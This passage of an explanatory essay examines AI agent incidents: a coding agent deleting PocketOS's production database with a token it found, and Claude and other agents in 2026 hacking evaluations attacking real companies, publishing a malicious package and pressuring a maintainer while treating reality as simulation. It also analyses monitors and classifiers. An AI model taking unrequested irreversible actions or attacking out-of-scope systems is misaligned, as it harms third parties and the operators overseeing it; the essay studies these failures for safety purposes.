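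Crane was right about operations but wrong about environments, since a project token covers only one environment. The custom domains presumably belonged to the live service, so the narrowest token for the job would have been a project token for production. That token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but the agent could probably still have used it to delete the production volume that held the database.

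The agent was meant to stay within its task in staging, but that limit existed only in its instructions. Railway's system checked the token, which was valid, and had no information about what Crane wanted the agent to work on.

### What the volume belonged to

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Railway's terminology made this an easy mistake. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. A customer could change where a single instance was attached, but the only command for deleting a volume removed all its data.

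If staging and production shared a volume, deleting the staging copy would also have destroyed the production copy. The agent hints that they did when it mentions failing to check whether the two environments shared an identification code. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms this, and the code may have belonged only to production.

Either way, the agent could have found out. The same guide lists read-only requests that return all the volumes in a project and the details of each instance, and the token would have allowed them.

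### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent's on-the-record confession that it had broken its safety rules.

An agent's own explanation of its mistake is weak evidence of the cause. A language model writes this explanation afterwards, drawing on the conversation so far and the wording of the question. It can often describe its commands accurately because they are in the conversation, but the reasons it gives may be merely plausible. An angry user's question about a deleted database also invites an apology. In *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, Gizmodo asks how anyone could expect the chatbot involved in a mistake to apportion the fault accurately. Landymore,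 in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

Railway confirms the deletion request, the token's broad access and the fact that the agent found the token on the user's machine, but the only evidence for the guess about staging is the agent's explanation. A log of what the agent read and wrote before it sent the request would be much more useful, but Crane's post reproduces only the request and the explanation.

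### Rules that could not block a command

PocketOS had given the agent written rules. One, in capitals and with an expletive, forbade guessing. Another forbade running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane says the rules the agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's instructions and with those PocketOS had written for the project.

Git manages versions of code, so the second rule did not literally cover a request to a cloud provider, though its purpose was clear enough. The rule against guessing helps only if the agent detects that it is guessing. Such instructions are, as Crane puts it, "advisory, not enforcing", so neither rule could stop a command.

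Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying a production environment. Crane does not say which guardrails were on, or whether he had let the agent run commands without approval. The request would have been hard to judge in any case, because it used `curl`, an ordinary tool for sending web requests, and identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb". A filter could have looked for the word `volumeDelete`, but a person would have had to look up the code to learn that the volume held production data.

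Crane cites earlier failures of Cursor's safeguards. In December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves. In that case, an agent told not to run anything had acknowledged the instruction and then run more commands.

### A delay that covered only the dashboard

Railway already had a good safeguard against mistaken deletions, but it only covered the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. A `volumeDelete` request sent directly to the programming interface deleted the data immediately and permanently.

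Railway's staff knew about the difference before the PocketOS incident. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reported a similar accident on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A database would not start because it had two volumes attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one with `volumeDelete`, but picked the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

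The customer's post does not mention an AI agent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) contrasts agents with people, who hesitate before a bad command. People probably hesitate more often, but this customer apparently chose the wrong volume while trying to solve the problem. A delay protects against mistakes by both agents and people, because it works even if no one notices the mistake in advance.

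### The backups and the recovery

PocketOS's recent backups seemed to have disappeared with the database. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its *Backups* lists among its caveats that wiping a volume deletes them all. Such backups help when somebody corrupts a few records, but not when the disk fails. About a year earlier, a customer called tlonny had asked about this risk in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping production by accident. Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to protect the backups.

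Crane noticed the loss quickly and within ten minutes had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X. Cooper replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

In the meantime, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

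Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. He says the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests at least some of them still existed. Neither he nor Cooper says exactly which copy Railway used.

On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. He and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact, so most of the two days was spent finding out that it was possible. If Railway keeps off-site copies for every customer, it might have been able to help antjanlaban too, but the employee who replied did not mention such copies.

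### The dispute over fault

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called "a legacy endpoint", an older part of the programming interface that lacked the delay. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faulted PocketOS for using the agent with access to live infrastructure. Another Railway customer, sungkhum, raised the incident on the company's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and a reply said that customers should be fine if they did not leave a production key in a random file.

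PocketOS bears some responsibility. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and its only usable backup outside the deleted volume was three months old. Railway had documented the weakness of its volume backups, though Crane complains that Railway buried the warning.

Cooper's description of the endpoint as "legacy" is less convincing. Railway's guide listed deleting a volume among the ordinary operations, without marking the command as out of date. Crane's token was also valid, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design steered customers towards tokens with more access than they needed. Railway was in the best position to prevent the loss, because delaying deletions on its side protects customers whatever tool they use and however carelessly they store their tokens. Railway added that delay within days.

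The agent still erred by taking an irreversible step that nobody had requested, when a harmless query might have shown what the volume contained. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but had thought his company was "protected".

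### Railway's changes

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and began delaying the deletion of backups. It said it would review how customers create tokens so that each token's level of access is obvious.

The new delay does not check whether a deletion has the right target. A customer who deletes a live volume will still have an outage, and must notice within 48 hours to get the data back. The loss is easy to notice when rental customers are waiting at the counter, but a company could miss the loss of an archive it opens once a month. In a later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway warns that only copies kept elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume, and advises customers to practise restoring them.

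Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which uses a common standard for linking AI models to other software. The customer chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, the tokens expire quickly, and the agent has a fixed set of tools. These limits would keep an agent from using the powers of a stray account token, as long as it used the server. But it could still apply a permitted tool to the wrong thing inside a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

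The recovery window appears to work for ordinary mistakes. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a customer reported accidentally deleting a production volume on 5 May. Railway's support bot replied that an emailed link would restore it within 48 hours, and the customer marked the problem as solved.

The delay can also confuse people who mean to delete something. In August 2026, a user reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's tools kept showing a success message even though the volume was still there. The delay was probably the reason, but nothing in the message indicated this. The user kept trying, and at one point attached the volume to a new service and deleted that service instead. A coding agent that received the same message might also look for another way to delete the volume.

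## AI agents that attacked a real company in place of a fictional one: Anthropic's 2026 incidents

Unlike the PocketOS agent, which deleted data belonging to the company using it, Claude agents that Anthropic was testing in 2026 broke into the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the tests. In four test runs, an agent that was supposed to attack a fictional company found a real one with nearly the same name and attacked it instead. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real.

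### The capture-the-flag exercise

A capture-the-flag exercise is a hacking test in which the participant has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of secret information, called the flag. AI companies use these exercises to find out how much damage an attacker could do with a new model. During them, Anthropic switches off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure what the model itself can do.

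According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agent gets a fictional scenario and can choose its method. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises that went wrong. Anthropic told the agents in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the agents had access. The prompt did not limit where the agents could look for the flag.

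Leaving out the list of systems an agent is allowed to attack is fairly harmless in a sealed environment, where everything the agent can reach belongs to the exercise. These agents had no such list, and their open connection let them reach the whole internet.

### A company with nearly the same name

For its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic looked most closely at the run with the most aggressive actions. In that run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a flag, the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. The agent took about 1,800 actions against the right target without finding it. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real company's website.

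Within about 100 actions, the agent had broken in, downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. It lost access about 50 actions later, when the company's system stopped responding. Three other runs of the same exercise attacked the same company. Anthropic said in July that this was the most serious impact it had identified.

The agent accepted the company as its target because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. The name was weak evidence, since an invented company can easily share one with a real business. Reaching the site seemed like stronger evidence, because without internet access the agent could only have reached systems that were part of the exercise. But the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website. If that was true, it had internet access, and reaching the site didn't show that the site was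 in scope.

The agent also found user accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. They could easily be mistaken for confirmation that the site belonged to the exercise, when they may only have shown that other agents had made the same mistake. The two Patriot batteries near Karbala may have similarly reinforced each other's error.

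### Three other incidents

The four incidents took seven runs in total, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | What it attacked | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company with nearly the same name as the target | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Systems that installed its malicious software package | The session timed out |
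| An internal research model | 1 | A company whose systems were near the target on the network | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | A third party's machine | The agent used up its budget of text |

Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One of these systems exposed its credentials, and the agent used them to enter its owner's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

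In the other two incidents, the exercise had become impossible. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent searched for it, scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a company's systems. The Opus 4.6 agent accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but a configuration error kept the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times and also broke into an outside system.

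A working way to end the exercise would have been a useful fallback. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The agent gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replays started later, with the agent already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 percent of them.

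### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents on a false belief caused by the misconfiguration. The agents had been told they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, since this was the newest of the three models involved in the incidents it knew about then.

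In September, Anthropic concluded that the models were also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, as they interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions, and recklessness, as they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's "confession".

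The research model's decision to stop also turned out to be less reassuring. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the agent backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If every further stretch of ten actions offered the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the agent might have carried on indefinitely.

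The misconfiguration still plays a large role in the September account. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet. But the misconfiguration explains how the agents could reach real companies, not why they kept attacking after seeing evidence that the companies were real. The September account is also better supported, because Anthropic changed what the agents could see and measured what they did next.

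### Mistaken authorisation

Anthropic paused the Opus 4.7 run at various points during the attack and asked the agent about its situation. In 89 percent of answers, the agent said the company was a real operating business, and in 75 percent it said it was authorised to access the system. All other answers were "unsure".

In a third question, the agent was asked what the system was. On average, it gave a 47 percent probability that the system belonged to a real company with an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent that someone had built it for the exercise, and 25 percent that it belonged to an unrelated company, in which case the agent would be attacking an outsider.

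Anthropic then asked the agent who had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system. The agent admitted every time that it had no authorisation. Anthropic also asked what the agent should do if it could not point to a specific grant, which made the question leading, and a language model may give in to pressure. But the question contained no new facts about the company or the exercise, so the agent could have checked for permission before the attack. When Anthropic replayed key moments without the question, the agent mentioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5 percent of the time.

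Unlike the Inverness camera, which mistook a head for the ball, Opus 4.7 mostly recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. Anthropic tested whether information about identity or authorisation mattered by editing the transcript and letting the agent continue.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get around a login | Acted against the site in some way |
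|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the site denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per version, which would mean the first two rows differ by a single replay. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, presumably because the agent already accepted that it was. The banner, which gave the agent information about permission, cut the more aggressive actions from about a fifth of replays to one in fifty, and the operator's note stopped them completely.

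No human took part between the agent's actions, so it had nobody to ask. Since it had not been given permission, the safe choice was to leave the site alone and report that it could not find the flag.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026, which it took for an invented date. When security scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

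Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the agent had seen, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the agent had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way in the original run. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but usually failed to once it had settled on the idea of a simulation, a weakness similar to that of a tracker with a false lock.

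The agent also became less willing to admit that it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, more than 1,000 actions later, that share had fallen to nearly zero.

The agent often carried on even when it acknowledged that the target might be real. In one experiment, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the agent committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the agent wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, much as before. When an added line stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, the agent no longer published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked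 for a simulated way to do so.

Anthropic also tried adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the agent never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 55 percent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 percent when three turns did.

This casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the agents off the internet. A statement in the opening prompt would have been many turns old by the time it mattered. The replays don't directly test that suggestion, because they added the reminder to a run that was already going wrong, and a clear prompt might keep an agent from going wrong in the first place. Anthropic later built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos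 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, so a written scope is not enough for this model.

It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 believed its environment was simulated when it wrote that it was. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

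### Months without an alarm

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the attacks as they happened. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had deliberately broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic halted its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. The next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April.

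Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed anything. That is a poor sign for detection by outside organisations, since one agent had deleted a user account and others had taken data or credentials.

The first search had also missed a group of runs with internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The company found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

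Network logs could have exposed the problem much earlier, because any connection to an outside address showed that the test environment was not isolated, regardless of the agent's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that it should have checked the connections before the tests and watched the runs live.

### Replaying the monitors

Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it knew about in July. One safeguard was the classifier in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding tool. The classifier checks each proposed action that the user has not explicitly allowed, and can block it before it happens. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

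| Run | Share of actions blocked | What the agent did after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the company, but kept gathering information |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action, which the classifier blocked again |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic expects that auto mode would have prevented harm in the first case and would have been broadly successful in the second. In the third, it might not have blocked enough to matter. The company suggests that this run looked too much like an ordinary exercise and that the classifier was instructed to allow those. Without a list of authorised systems, a monitor has to rely on appearances, as the agent did.

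The filters against hacking would have stopped all three runs, but they would also have blocked attacks on the correct target, because they reacted to the opening instructions, before the agent had attacked anything. Anthropic switches the filters off for these tests because it could not run the tests otherwise. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake about the target as the agent.

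Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run when an agent probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic says the monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. They suit the problem better because an unexpected connection is suspicious whether or not the agent has described its surroundings correctly.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

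The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident within days. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

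In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

On the morning of 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, AISI's general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The alarm depended on traffic, so it worked regardless of how the agent explained its actions. The detection was also partly luck, because the traffic that stood out came from the agent's use of an anonymity network to get around a website's restrictions.

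AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the recent incidents had different causes but shared one failure, a lack of monitoring. AISI had some monitoring, but none built to watch the exercise itself.

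The agents' beliefs are harder to establish. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

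In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, adding facts that showed the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in every replay, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

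The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In one, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. How far such a clue should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(clue if simulated) / P(clue if real)

Human programmers who use Claude have such files too. If the file is about equally likely in both cases, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured a simulation. Ordinary carelessness should produce some errors in the other direction, so the one-sided pattern supports their conclusion that the model's drive to finish the task biased its reasoning. They note that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they had little information about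 how Anthropic trained the model.

### How much the tests show

All of these agents were being tested, with instructions to attack something and the usual filters off. Customers rarely use a model that way, and Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore very weak evidence of how often deployed agents attack the wrong company. The six runs found in Anthropic's first search, out of 141,006 examined, don't give a useful rate either, because many of the 141,006 may have had no internet access.

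The tests are stronger evidence about how such mistakes develop. The agents' mistakes affected real companies and their data. The investigators also had complete records and could replay the runs with different information, which nobody has done publicly for the Antigravity or PocketOS deletions. The replays are limited because another model usually simulated the responses to the agent's actions, and other models graded many of the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between versions of a replay than in any single percentage.

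Some of the errors probably depend more on the test setting than others do. An agent in ordinary use has less reason to think that the whole internet is fake. The Opus 4.7 agent's assumption that it was allowed to use whatever it could reach seems more likely to recur. The PocketOS agent assumed something similar in commercial use when it used the token it had found.

### Newer models

AISI and Anthropic both tested later models in simulated exercises based on the incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

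| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | – | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests, and later Claude models did much better. The percentages depend heavily on the design of the test. Opus 5 scored 1 percent in one and 31 percent in Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and used a second model that tried to provoke harmful ones. The models also have not improved steadily, since Opus 4.7, which attacked the real company, did slightly better in Anthropic's exercise than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

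When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 run from the point where the agent found the real company, Mythos 5.1 held back on the next turn in about 82 percent of replays, Opus 5 in just under half, and Opus 4.7 itself in about 17 percent. The replays covered only one turn, and the newer models were continuing another model's work, so the results do not show what either would do over a whole run.

The models' suspicions make the results harder to interpret. A model that correctly recognises a simulation may attack because nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. A model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may instead hold back. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2 percent of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot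 tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra is even harder to assess because it stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Anthropic has a partial explanation for why Mythos 5 did so badly. It trained one version with a few exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and a second version without them. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it despite slightly worse results on its alignment tests. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a halfway point with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

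### Outside review

METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to staff, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the evaluators also have employee-level access to internal systems. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

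As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation. In October it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review relied solely on a risk report Anthropic wrote in August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run so that others can check its analysis. It has withheld the Opus 4.7 transcripts to protect the company the agents attacked, so the public evidence on that case still comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

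## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The public evidence is stronger for some cases than others. Investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash to a tenth of a second, while the account of the Antigravity deletion relies mainly on one user's logs and video. The times in the table run from the start of the error, or from a product's release, until someone or something recognised the error.

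| Case | Intended target | What the system took for it | Evidence available at the time | What caught the error | Time taken | Was the harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverness camera | Ball | Linesman's head | Players gathered elsewhere | Viewers and commentator | During the match | No, but slight |
| Mariner 4 | Canopus | Earthlight and four other stars | Order of stars during the roll | Engineers with a computed star map | About a day | Yes |
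| Rosetta, March 2015 | Stars | Dust | Gyroscope readings | On-board monitor | About a day | Yes, apart from lost close flybys |
| Eindhoven | 3-degree path | 9-degree path | Altitude and distance | Captain, then stall warning | Seconds | No lasting harm |
| Patriot, Tornado | Missile | Friendly aircraft | Published return route, known elsewhere | Nothing in time | After the shootdown | No |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Missile | Friendly aircraft or radar interference | Disputed | Nothing in time | After the shootdown | No |
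| Mountain View | Its own lane | Probably the gap between two lanes | Disappearance of the car ahead | Nothing in time | After the crash | No |
| Tempe | Pedestrian crossing the road | Vehicle, bicycle or unknown object | Her earlier positions, changing labels | The software's own collision prediction | 4.4 seconds, with 1.2 left | No |
| Hospital score | Need for care | Expected cost | Diagnoses in the same claims | Outside researchers | Years | Only for future patients |
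| Facebook | Meaningful interaction | Reactions and comments | User surveys | Employees | Months, and about three years to fix | Only for future posts |
| GPT-4o | Good answers | Answers users approve of | Expert testers' unease | User feedback | About three days | Model yes, advice already taken no |
| Antigravity | Cache folder | Whole drive | Path of the project folder | User | After the deletion | Mostly no |
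| PocketOS | Credential problem in staging | Production database | Read-only queries | Founder | Minutes | Yes, after two days |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Fictional company | Real company | Signs of a live business, no permission | Search of old records | Up to three months | Not for data already taken |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | Simulated systems | Real project and its maintainer | Signs that the maintainer was real | Network monitoring | Three days | No real-world harm found |

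### Where the correction came from

Most of the corrections came from information that did not depend on the lock. Mariner 4's engineers had a computed star map, Rosetta had gyroscopes, and the UK institute had records of network traffic. The hospital researchers had blood tests, which showed how sick patients were regardless of how much their care had cost.

There are exceptions. Mariner 4 falsely locked onto the star Alderamin, but a crude internal check ended the lock because the star was too faint for the tracker's limits. The Uber car could have predicted the collision with its existing sensors if it had observed the woman it was tracking for longer. One of Anthropic's agents stopped when it recognised a real company, although it seldom did so in replays.

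Independent information also did not help when it failed to reach anyone who could act on it. An operations centre knew the Tornado's route home, but the battery had only a relay to its own headquarters. The pattern is also partly a selection effect, because a false lock that no available information contradicts goes undiscovered and cannot appear in the table.

### Healthy by their own measure

Systems that optimised a quantity fit the second generalisation best. The hospital score predicted cost accurately, Facebook's new ranking slowed the fall in comments, and trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Antigravity's command would also have passed a check that the cache had been deleted.

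Other systems showed signs of trouble that their designers had not treated as evidence of a wrong target. The 737's deviation from the glide slope grew after the autopilot captured the glide slope, the Uber software kept changing the label it assigned, and Earthlight gave Mariner 4 no usable direction.

Two of the AI agents had stalled on their original tasks before they pursued the wrong target. The Opus 4.7 agent had searched at length for its flag, the PocketOS agent was stuck on a credential mismatch, and each then looked for another way forward. A long period without progress may therefore be a more useful warning for agents than a poor score is for a tracker.

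### People as the last check

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to act, and the Tempe operator got her alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The hospital's doctors had more time but little information about patients who seldom came in. Some of Facebook's staff had time, data and good reason to doubt the ranking, but they lacked the authority to change it.

Mariner 4's engineers are the clearest exception, because they expected the first lock to be wrong and had planned how to check it. The captain at Eindhoven also recognised the false glide slope two seconds before the stall warning, and the maintainer refused Mythos 5's code despite its pressure.

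Psychologists were studying why people miss such errors long before AI agents existed. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's prompts, or to do nothing when it gives none, even when other information shows the system is wrong.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer aid. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were completely reliable, and told those with the aid that it was very good but not infallible. When the gauges showed a problem and the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events, while students with only gauges missed 3 percent of the same events. When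 the aid prompted a wrong action, students with the aid erred about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted the prompt.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough evidence of a fire.

### Supervising AI in 2026

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the supplied checks. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 percent of the tasks where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

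In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often their checks could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so the overall figure depends on the defects the researchers chose.

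Medical expertise does not remove the problem. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The participants had read that the system was 96 percent accurate. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the researchers lowered its accuracy from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent.

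Participants rejected more than half of the AI's answers in the last block, when every answer was wrong. Yet only one in eight said afterwards, without being specifically asked, that the system had become less reliable. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, which is often proposed as a way to keep people's judgement independent. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, but after seeing the AI's answers they got only 52 percent right in the last block, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in their own judgement dropped faster than their trust in the AI. A real fault would probably be less extreme than the one in the experiment, which could make it less harmful but also harder to notice.

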